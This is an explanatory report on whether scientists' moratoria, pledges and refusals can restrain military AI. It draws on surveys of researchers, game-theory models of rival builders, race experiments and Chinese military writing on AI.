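# Scientist-led moratoria, pledges and norms as routes to restraint in military AI

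## What scientists' restraint means and how it can be tested

Scientist-led restraint is when researchers and engineers try to slow or steer a military technology by limiting their own work on it. They may refuse to build a weapon, pause a risky line of research, leave a result unpublished, or press for rules that others then follow. Physicists tried it with the atomic bomb and biologists with genetic engineering, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are trying it now. Armed forces need skilled people to make military AI, so supporters of restraint hope that if those people decline on both sides of a rivalry, the technology will arrive later, in a different form, or not at all.

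In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter about military uses of AI (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Anthropic, another AI developer, had refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signers asked their own employers to do the same. They wrote that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that its competitor would yield first, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." By March nearly 900 had signed (Fortune, 2026), a small share of the two companies' combined workforce of around 200,000. The signers lived under one government, and organisers could verify their names and publish the count. A researcher has much less evidence of what a counterpart in a rival state's weapons laboratory will do.

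### What military AI covers

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, command and weapons. Some uses are far from the fighting, such as the US Army's work with AI and robot boats to move supplies around the Pacific, described in *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Hlad, 2026). Decision support is closer to the fighting, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) covers one such tool. Targeting software identifies and recommends what to strike. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not amount to human control of targeting, because the software shortens the time in which anyone could step in, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

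An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its standard example is anti-missile defences on warships, which detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves.

The same is true outside the United States. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of systems, including Israel's Lavender, already in use for command and targeting; ChatBIT, a command aid that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has demonstrated; and Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly find it by itself.

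Most objectors to military AI oppose only some uses of it. The ICRC (2026) wants binding rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. One of its experts, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), named two classes for prohibition: weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on targets, duration, area and situation, with effective human supervision. A ship's missile defence meets these conditions fairly easily, since it usually works in a controlled setting against plainly military objects, while a drone that hunts individual soldiers through a town does not.

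AI researchers add concerns from their own field. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert, and a border system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They also fear that governments will hamper research by classifying university work or restricting scientists' travel. Software that routes fuel and spare parts raises few of these concerns.

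The definition of an autonomous weapon determines what a pledge against building one rules out. Critics of the definition that the United States has submitted to the UN, which resembles the ICRC's, complain that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, was an autonomous weapon in the late 1980s and used no machine learning. A program that only advises on whom to kill falls outside the definition, so an engineer who has pledged not to build autonomous weapons in the usual sense can build one without breaking the pledge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore put a system under special oversight if it depends on modern AI methods and that AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human in charge.

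AI is also dual use, with both civilian and military applications. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and conclude that states might prohibit certain uses but could not keep AI out of war entirely. Individual researchers also have difficulty separating civilian from military work. A physicist who declines to design a warhead knows what the work was for, but someone who improves image recognition for a civilian laboratory may never learn which weapon it ended up in.

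### The forms restraint can take

People use the terms for restraint loosely, but they mean different things. A moratorium is an agreed or announced pause on a defined kind of work, usually until a condition is met. An abstention pledge is a public promise by people or organisations not to take part in a defined kind of work. Withholding publication means doing the work but not publishing some or all of it. A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, and those who breach it face criticism or other penalties. A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states.

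| Form | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What a breach brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Whoever announces or joins it: researchers, a company, a state | Until the condition is met or a party pulls out | Criticism, and a reason for others to resume |
| Abstention pledge | The signers only | Usually open-ended, though a signer can leave | Damage to the signer's reputation |
| Withheld publication | The authors, and editors who cooperate | Until someone publishes or rediscovers the result | Disclosure, which nobody can reverse |
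| Norm | Everyone of whom the group expects compliance, signature or not | As long as the expectation survives | Criticism, exclusion or other social and political costs |
| Treaty | The states that join | The treaty's term, or until a state withdraws | Legal responsibility, and whatever remedies the text provides |

States, like scientists, declare moratoria. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, describes state moratoria as voluntary, politically but not legally binding, and revocable at any time. They seldom come with verification, the means for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment. Other states would detect a nuclear test, but they might miss quiet preparations for one or continued production of material for warheads.

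State moratoria have had mixed results. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council paused nuclear testing before they negotiated a test ban treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but Cleobury in 2024 regarded not testing as an international norm. Four of the five also declared moratoria on making fissile material for weapons, but this did not persuade China or Pakistan to negotiate. Scientists who declare a moratorium face a further difficulty because they do not control their state's laboratories.

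Scientists also cannot conclude arms control agreements, which Lamberth and Scharre define as agreements that *states* make to control weapons. States discuss such an agreement on autonomous weapons in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), CCW members left Geneva in November 2026 with two more years of drafting ahead and no decision on whether the text will be legally binding.

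Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to make little difference to whether arms control succeeds, so pledges and norms could work without legal force. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. But Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mostly because they fear that rivals will respond to a violation in kind. Researchers cannot threaten such retaliation, so their restraint has to work through other means, such as making arguments or withdrawing their labour.

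### Three links

That route has three links:

- Similar deliberation: researchers in rival states weigh the same reasons and reach similar conclusions, with or without contact.
- Influence: one side's arguments or example change what the other side does.
- Effect on the state: the researchers' restraint changes what their government builds, buys or fields.

Researchers on both sides might hold back because they deliberate in similar ways or because they influence each other, and either might be enough on its own. But their restraint must also affect what the state does, because otherwise the weapon will be built without them.

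To have influence, scientists need a channel, such as an epistemic community or Track II dialogue. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and advise policymakers. Track II dialogue consists of unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different states. Both can also help with the last link if the participants can influence ministers at home.

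An invented example shows that these links can hold or fail separately. Two rival states, Arvia and Belmar, each employ a team to write software that lets small drones find and attack soldiers. Both teams study their test results, conclude that the drones will mistake farmers for soldiers, and resign. The teams deliberated in very similar ways, but neither influenced the other because neither had heard of the other. Both defence ministries then hire contractors, who finish the software on time.

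In another version of the story, Belmar's engineers think the software is good enough, but Arvia's team has publicly resigned and the Belmarians fear that colleagues abroad will shun them if they carry on, so they quit too. Arvia's example influenced them even though the two teams had different reasons for quitting. The ministries still have the code, and army programmers complete it.

Or suppose that Arvia has only one team capable of the work. The team refuses, the ministry finds no substitute, and the programme slips by three years. Belmar's engineers are not swayed by argument or by the Arvian team's example, and they deliver on schedule. Restraint has delayed only Arvia's programme, and Arvia's soldiers now face a weapon they cannot match. Critics have this outcome in mind when they warn that rivals will exploit scientists' scruples. How much it should worry a researcher depends on how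 good or bad each possible outcome would be and on how likely the rival's scientists are to refuse as well.

### Four questions for every case

History rarely separates the links so neatly. The same four questions therefore apply to each historical case:

1. Did counterparts in the rival state weigh the same reasons?
2. Did one side's restraint change the other side's conduct?
3. Did either state build less, or later, than it otherwise would have?
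4. What else could explain the result?

Letters, minutes and reports from the time are the best evidence on the first question. Memoirs are weaker, because people may misremember having had doubts if their refusal later came to look honourable. On the second question, the order of events alone proves little. If one side stops in March and the other in June, both may have run into the same technical obstacle. Signs that one side considered its rival's example in its own deliberations are much stronger evidence.

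Answering the third question requires a baseline, such as a budget, an order or a schedule that the state set before anyone objected. Changes in design should also count, because objectors have achieved something if a government adds a human veto to a weapon or narrows its list of targets, even if it builds no fewer weapons.

The fourth question most often undermines an appealing account of restraint. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War by bombing only military targets, a case of restraint in which scientists played no part. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's initial restraint to fear that Britain would retaliate, though an observer in early 1940 might have credited law or common decency. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Such a fast collapse after one accident suggests that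 the restraint rested more on mutual fear than on shared conviction. The case was not unusual. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James D. Morrow, who concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" after studying violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a breach by one side almost always brought a breach by the other.

### The trouble with famous cases

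The choice of cases can determine what a study concludes about restraint. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the familiar record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed better than they remember abandoned projects. These include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most ended without a bomb. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper analysis.

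Maas also thinks that observers misread motives. When a state drops a promising weapon out of caution, people tend to decide afterwards that it could never have worked. That surely happens, but anyone who hopes that scientists can hold back an arms race is at least as tempted to make the opposite mistake, and to credit restraint when the weapon was simply unattractive. Maas grants that cost, redundancy and doubts about viability explain some of the cases, and that political infighting explains others.

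Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. The ban on blinding lasers, which has succeeded so far, came before armies had learned to rely on them. A list of successes like these would show that restraint works when armed forces have little at stake, but not whether it works in other cases.

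The most informative cases are those in which a government wanted a weapon and could pay for it, but some of its scientists held back. The sample should also include weapons that went ahead over scientists' objections, even if these cases reflect poorly on the profession.

Lessons from even a fair sample of past cases may not apply to AI. Maas notes that technologies that states gave up unilaterally tended to have a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked them. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Companies sell it at every stage of its development, so the skills and much of the software that a military programme needs will exist even if no one sets out to build a weapon.

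## Whether one researcher's refusal is evidence about a rival's

An engineer who refuses to work on an autonomous weapon usually cannot find out whether her counterpart in a rival state has refused too, but her own decision may be evidence. If the two have similar training, read the same papers and worry about the same failures, whatever persuaded one may well have persuaded the other. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether anyone should act on this kind of evidence.

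### Two builders and four outcomes

Suppose one builder in Arvia and one in Belmar, the two invented rivals, must each decide without contact whether to build a weapon or abstain. The Arvian's payoff is T if she builds while the Belmarian abstains, R if both abstain, P if both build, and S if she abstains alone. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if each of them ranks T first, then R, then P, then S. The game is older than the story about prisoners. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited them to think about military strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

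Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The Arvian does better by building, whatever the Belmarian does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if he builds. He can reason in the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained.

That argument treats the Belmarian's decision as fixed. Now let p be the chance that he abstains if she abstains, and q the chance that he abstains if she builds. Abstaining pays for her when

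pR + (1 − p)S > qT + (1 − q)P

With these numbers the condition becomes 3p > 1 + 4q. If he is equally likely to match her choice whether she builds or abstains, so that q = 1 − p, abstaining is better for her once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If her choice is no evidence about his, then p = q and building is always better, even if she is sure that he will abstain. In general, p must exceed q by more than 1/3. When q is 20%, p must be above 60%, and when q is 50% or more, no value of p is high enough.

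The threshold is higher when abstaining alone has worse consequences. If S is −10 instead of 0, because the unarmed side would lose a war, the threshold rises from 5/7 to 15/17, or about 88%.

### Whether likeness can separate p from q

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that likeness alone can make p high and q low. In 1983 he offered twenty friends a game with the same payoffs in dollars. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter reasoned that if the game has a logical answer, it is the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Then either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone gets more if all cooperate. Among people who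 reason this way and count on one another to do so, whom Hofstadter called "superrational", p is 1 and q is 0.

Fourteen of the twenty defected. They got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15. At least three of the six had not followed Hofstadter's argument. One flipped a coin, one said that cooperating would feel better, and one did not want to appear in a magazine as a defector. Another friend, Scott Buresh, reasoned from his similarity to the others but still defected. He felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were similar, and so correctly expected six or seven cooperators. But he treated that number as fixed whatever he did, which amounts to setting p equal to q, and on that assumption defecting pays more.

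Decision theorists disagree about whether Buresh made a mistake. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the results one should expect on learning that one had done it, so any correlation between the two builders' choices matters. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The Arvian cannot affect a man she has no contact with, so causal theorists conclude that p equals q and she should build.

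The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million. Causal theorists take both, since the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

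Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor, because a second person in the same predicament is a rough replica of the first. The replica can be very rough. In Lewis's example, a prisoner gains $1,000 by defecting and $1 million if the other holds back. Evidential and causal decision theory then disagree as soon as the other is more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier to hold back if the prisoner holds back than if he defects. Hofstadter's payoffs required a gap of more than 33 percentage points, because the other's restraint mattered much less relative to the reward for defecting. A researcher who thinks that her own weapon would add little to her country's safety, but that a rival's would be a catastrophe, is closer to Lewis's case. If evidential theory is right,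 even a slight likeness to her rival should be enough for her to refuse.

Lewis thought it was not right, and would have defected "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". The most serious objection to the evidential view is that it confuses producing a good result with receiving good news. Suppose that a gene causes both a disease and a craving for some harmless food. Someone who declines the food gets encouraging evidence about her genes, but she is no healthier and misses a meal she would have enjoyed. The Arvian's refusal seems similar. If the Belmarian's decision is already in a sealed file, the Arvian's refusal may make her more hopeful about the contents, but it cannot change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation between such "psychological twins" as "auspicious but not efficacious". The game theorist Ken Binmore calls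 the argument from likeness the "Symmetry Fallacy".

Causal theorists have to explain why people who take their advice do worse. Two near-copies who follow causal theory both build and get 1 each, while two who follow evidential theory both abstain and get 3 each. The usual reply is that some situations reward irrational people, and that each of the two who abstained would have done even better by building. Lewis made a parallel point about Newcomb's problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that the players never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it. Leslie (1991) rejected such replies, holding that if a true double is bound to do whatever one does, acting is as good as causing the double to act. Some causal theorists concede that it can be rational to cultivate a cooperative disposition in advance. That helps the Arvian only if the Belmarian can detect her disposition and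 respond to it, in which case she is influencing him.

Everyday intuitions do not settle the dispute, as Horwich (2022) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*. But a real researcher may not need to settle it, because her own choice is often weak evidence of what others will do. Suppose she has no idea how common refusal is among people like her, and treats every proportion from none to all as equally likely. If she counts her own refusal as the first observation, her estimate that the next person will refuse rises from a half to two-thirds. If she builds, it falls to one-third. With those values of p and q, building is still slightly better in Hofstadter's game, with an expected payoff of about 2.33 against 2 for refusing. Any further information shrinks the gap between p and q. After the first seven of Hofstadter's friends had answered, two of them cooperating, the same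 method gives p = 40% and q = 30%.

Self-knowledge also weakens the evidence that one researcher's refusal gives about a rival's. Suppose both builders would refuse for the same reason, a horror of killing civilians by mistake. Once the Arvian has noticed this horror in herself, she already has whatever evidence it gives about the Belmarian, and she learns nothing more by refusing. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential theory, because it assumes that people can feel the inner cause of their choice. On this defence p again equals q, so evidential and causal theory both recommend building. The defence can fail, because people may misread their motives or not know how those motives lead to a decision. Even so, a researcher who has thought hard about her reasons should expect to learn little about a stranger from the act of refusing.

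### When both sides prefer joint restraint

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each builder would most like to be the only one with the weapon. Some researchers would not, perhaps because they think the weapon will misidentify targets in anyone's hands, or that a lead would last only until others copied it. If they would rather nobody had it, they are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

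| Outcome for the Arvian | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| She builds and the Belmarian abstains (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both abstain (R) | 3 | 4 |
| Both build (P) | 1 | 1 |
| She abstains and the Belmarian builds (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, abstaining is the Arvian's better choice when 4p > 1 + 2q. Even if her choice is no evidence about the Belmarian's, so that p = q, she should abstain if she thinks he is more likely than not to do so. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on this. Support for AI weapons in polls depends partly on whether rivals are building them, which fits this game better than the prisoner's dilemma, where building is best whatever the rival does.

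Communication therefore matters more here than likeness. In the prisoner's dilemma, news that the Belmarian will abstain makes building more tempting for the Arvian, but in the assurance game it gives her a reason to abstain as well. She should still be wary of a bare promise, because a Belmarian who secretly means to build also wants her to abstain, which raises his payoff from 1 to 3. It is more useful for her to abstain first where he can see it, since he then does best to abstain too and get 4 instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would respond to the same step by building, to get 5 instead of 3.

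Trust may also have to be much higher than one half. If abstaining alone would be a military disaster, with S at −4, the threshold rises to five-sixths. Restraint is also harder with more players, as in a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but a single press leaves everyone who refrained with nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if a player thinks the chance that all nineteen others will refrain is above one in ten, which requires each of them to be about 89% reliable. Wolf said he would press. Likeness between the players undermines restraint in this game, because a player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, and so wavers more. Hofstadter, who would not press, worried about this effect, which he called "reverberant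 doubt".

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people in a race pay close attention to their rival's last move. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. Each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of losing everything after winning or tying. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of such a loss was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

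These patterns came from exploratory analysis, which cannot show that one player's move caused the next. Unlike rival weapons laboratories, the players could also see all of each other's moves. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that restraint spreads or breaks down more through what each side sees the other do than through private reasoning about how alike they are.

### From researchers to states

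Even if researchers in rival countries are exactly alike, one researcher's refusal might not be evidence that the rival government will fail to get the weapon, because a ministry does not need every qualified person. Suppose that 2,000 people in Belmar could do the work and the project needs 200. Refusal stops the project only if more than 1,800 of them, or 90%, refuse. Now suppose that the Arvian's own refusal convinces her that 85% of Belmar's engineers will refuse, when she had previously expected 50%. The ministry would then have 300 willing people instead of 1,000, which is still more than it needs. If she cares about whether Belmar gets the weapon, the p in her calculation has to be the chance that the project stops, which is close to zero both before and after she revises her estimate.

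To stop a project, the share of qualified people who refuse must exceed 1 minus the ratio of people needed to people qualified. Refusal is therefore most effective when skills are scarce. If only 20 people have a skill and the project needs 15 of them, six refusals are enough. Better software tools make refusal less effective. If they cut the staff needed in Belmar from 200 to 50, more than 97.5% would have to refuse. Refusal below the threshold may still delay a project or make it more expensive, as the ministry searches longer, pays more or hires less able people.

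A threshold also weakens each engineer's reason to refuse. Her refusal stops the project only if exactly 1,800 others have refused. If fewer have, the project goes ahead anyway, and if more have, it has already stopped. Voters in a large election face the same problem. She may still refuse because she does not want to take part, whatever the effect, but that reason does not depend on what anyone in Belmar does.

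An engineer's refusal is poor evidence about the people a rival ministry will hire. Engineers abroad who most resemble her will also refuse, so the ministry will recruit people with fewer doubts, a greater fear of the enemy or a greater need for the salary. The United States found people to build the hydrogen bomb although its government's leading scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme. Governments may also rank the outcomes differently from their researchers. Engineers in two countries may all prefer joint restraint while working for ministries that would each prefer to be the only one armed.

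### Pledges with penalties

A pledge can change the payoffs, which have so far been held fixed. Suppose both builders promise to abstain, and whoever builds while the other keeps the promise loses 2.5 in reputation, contracts or access to colleagues. In the original prisoner's dilemma, this lowers T from 5 to 2.5, which is less than R. The result is an assurance game, in which each builder should abstain if the other is more than two-thirds likely to abstain, even when p = q.

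*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of pledges in an AI race. The model covers civilian developers choosing between safe and unsafe work, not researchers choosing whether to build weapons at all. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. Safe work costs more and is slower, while unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains. Each developer belongs to a population in which everyone tends to copy whoever is doing well, rather than reasoning about what others think.

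In the main runs, unsafe work is 50% faster than safe work. Safety is better for the group once the risk of disaster exceeds one-third, but developers settle on it without intervention only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Between those figures, individual developers benefit from unsafe work at the group's expense. Below one-third, risk-taking is better for everyone in the model.

Before a race, each developer may offer to pledge to work safely, and the pledge holds only if both agree. If a developer then breaks the pledge, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down as a penalty, though the partner may lose some speed in doing so. Developers who never pledged face no penalty.

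Pledges help most in part of the middle range, where the developers who come to dominate commit, keep their word and punish partners who break theirs. When the risk is low, developers who openly decline to commit prevail, so the pledge, unlike a rule that punished all unsafe work, does not suppress risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers sign and cheat. Penalties from an institution produce similar results, though smaller penalties do less to curb unsafe work in the middle range.

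Military AI departs from several of these assumptions. In the model, partners can see and punish violations, but a rival state can hide its work, and foreign engineers have few ways to penalise it. A careless developer in the model also loses its own winnings in a disaster, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon may mostly harm people on the other side. Where pledges help most, the developers who come to dominate work unsafely if the other party declines to commit, while an engineer who pledges never to build autonomous weapons does so whatever rivals do. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which developers who are willing to commit work safely even if the other party is not, and found similar levels of safety. At higher risks, the developers who do best in the main runs always work safely and sign nothing. But working safely in the model protects a developer from its own disaster, and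 abstaining from a weapon may bring no such benefit.

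## What researchers in rival states say about military AI

An engineer who wonders what her counterpart in a rival state would do can at least read what people like him have said about military AI. Researchers have answered surveys on it, and officers and defence engineers have written about it in journals. If experts on both sides object to the same uses for the same reasons, it is more plausible that they deliberate in similar ways. But the evidence is lopsided, because researchers in the United States and Europe have told pollsters in confidence whether they would refuse military work, while much of the published Chinese opinion comes from people whose job is to help the PLA.

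### Opposition grows as the work gets closer to killing

The most detailed survey on refusal is now seven years old. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 machine-learning researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey, and the results appeared in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

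Each respondent considered two of three military or intelligence uses of AI, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them. Those who objected to a use also said what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. The survey defined lethal autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does.

| Response (share of everyone asked) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance for intelligence agencies | Military logistics |
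|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Support | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Would avoid the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2% |

A quarter of those who considered autonomous weapons said they would speak out publicly, and 45% said they would sign a petition. Few researchers objected to military work as such, since supporters of work on logistics outnumbered opponents three to one.

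Even this much opposition to autonomous weapons might not stop a project. In the earlier example, Belmar's ministry needed 200 of the 2,000 people who could do the work. If those 2,000 shared the views of Zhang's respondents, about 430 would support the work or be neutral, more than twice as many as the ministry needed.

American engineers were more relaxed about military work in general. In spring 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI staff at US companies. Of those who gave a view, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). The paper's title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, quotes one respondent's best reason to accept Pentagon work and another's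 best reason to turn it down. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with another survey, and in both most technology professionals were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

Willingness varied widely with the type of project. Aiken and colleagues described one hypothetical contract to each person and asked whether they would work on it if their employer won it. Of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle, eight were. These groups are tiny, but the direction matches Zhang's results, and a headset is very different from a weapon that picks its own targets.

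The two surveys also reached different people. Just over half of Aiken's respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, while 80% of Zhang's worked at least partly in universities. People familiar with Pentagon work seem more willing to do it. Those who had worked on Pentagon projects felt more positive about them, though people who disliked the idea may have avoided such employers.

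Both surveys had low response rates, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents resembled non-respondents in sex and region but were more likely to work in academia and had weaker citation records. In the extreme case where no non-respondent strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, the true share would be about 10%, not 58%. The problem is worse for Aiken and colleagues, who emailed about 4,000 people and heard from 160, or 4%. Leaving defence out of the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, so the topic may not be why people didn't respond.

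Saying that one would resign is also much easier than resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse, a decision that 59% of Zhang's respondents supported a year later. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so it might have provoked fewer resignations than such a weapon would. Still, the episode is a reason to treat the 31% figure as a measure of feeling rather than a forecast, particularly because that survey option included people who would only threaten to resign. Opinion may also have changed since the survey, with the arrival of ChatGPT, the full-scale war in Ukraine and this year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

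### Moral objections and practical ones

An engineer may object to a weapon because she thinks a machine should never decide to kill, because she expects this machine to make mistakes, or because she fears that two sides' machines could turn a border incident into a war. Her reason affects how long her refusal will last. Suppose Arvia's drone software mistakes one farmer in 20 for a soldier, and a new version cuts the error to one in 10,000. If she was worried only about mistakes, she can go back to work. If she had a moral objection, she will still refuse. If she feared escalation, she may be more worried than before, because the army will now trust the drones with more tasks.

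When Aiken and colleagues asked American engineers for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon project, 59% of those who gave one mentioned harm. Some had moral objections to war, autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and others to any work that might help to kill people. A few had practical worries, such as officials who did not understand the limits of AI. Others complained about restrictions on publishing, paperwork and security clearances. These complaints may deter some recruits, but they have nothing to do with restraint, and a better contract would remove them.

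Chinese defence experts, at least in print, worry about whether military AI will work. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Many of the experts had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough for war. They feared that it might start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or perform poorly in combat. They also worried about poor military data, weak sensors, and inadequate standards and testing.

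Such papers suggest that Chinese strategists are concerned about these dangers. But many of the same experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and feared that the PLA was behind. They recommended technologies that China should develop to make up its shortcomings. An expert who reasons like this may favour temporary restraint, delaying a system until it passes its tests.

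The contrast between American experts' moral concerns and Chinese experts' technical ones may have more to do with occupation, and with the questions each study asked, than with nationality. Aiken's respondents worked for civilian companies. Of the 59 papers Bresnick reviewed, 20 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry, against 12 from academics at universities without PLA ties. Bresnick also looked mainly at technology, standards and testing, although some of the papers discussed ethics and law. In Bresnick's comparison, the two militaries appear to face several of the same problems, including cyber security, communications in intense fighting and untrustworthy AI. Defence specialists in rival states may well think alike, but mostly about which problems need fixing.

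More recent PLA writing points the same way. For RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They conclude that the PLA intends to use AI to strengthen its "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics also comes up often in official coverage. They find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that AI will be hard to integrate and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. These problems give the PLA reason both to be cautious about particular systems and to spend more on them.

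In January 2025 the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. They treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Both were at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who had held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI could reduce miscalculation but also make leaders overconfident, and that its advantages in attack could make striking first the best defence. They warn that countries may field immature weapons, and ask whether humans could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

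Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma that Western critics of autonomous weapons would recognise. AGI will deter the enemy much less if commanders do not let it fire weapons, but letting it do so puts human lives in the hands of a machine with no stake in them. They conclude that AI must remain under human control because people may misuse it and because it will never be free of bias. So moral concern appears in Chinese military writing alongside worries about reliability and escalation.

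Rong and Hu nevertheless recommend preparation rather than abstention. They want the PLA to study AGI "deeply, so as not to fall behind", and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it. They treat the danger that both sides will rush as a reason for their own side to prepare, much as the builders in the prisoner's dilemma do. In an afterword, an editor adds that nobody can halt technological development.

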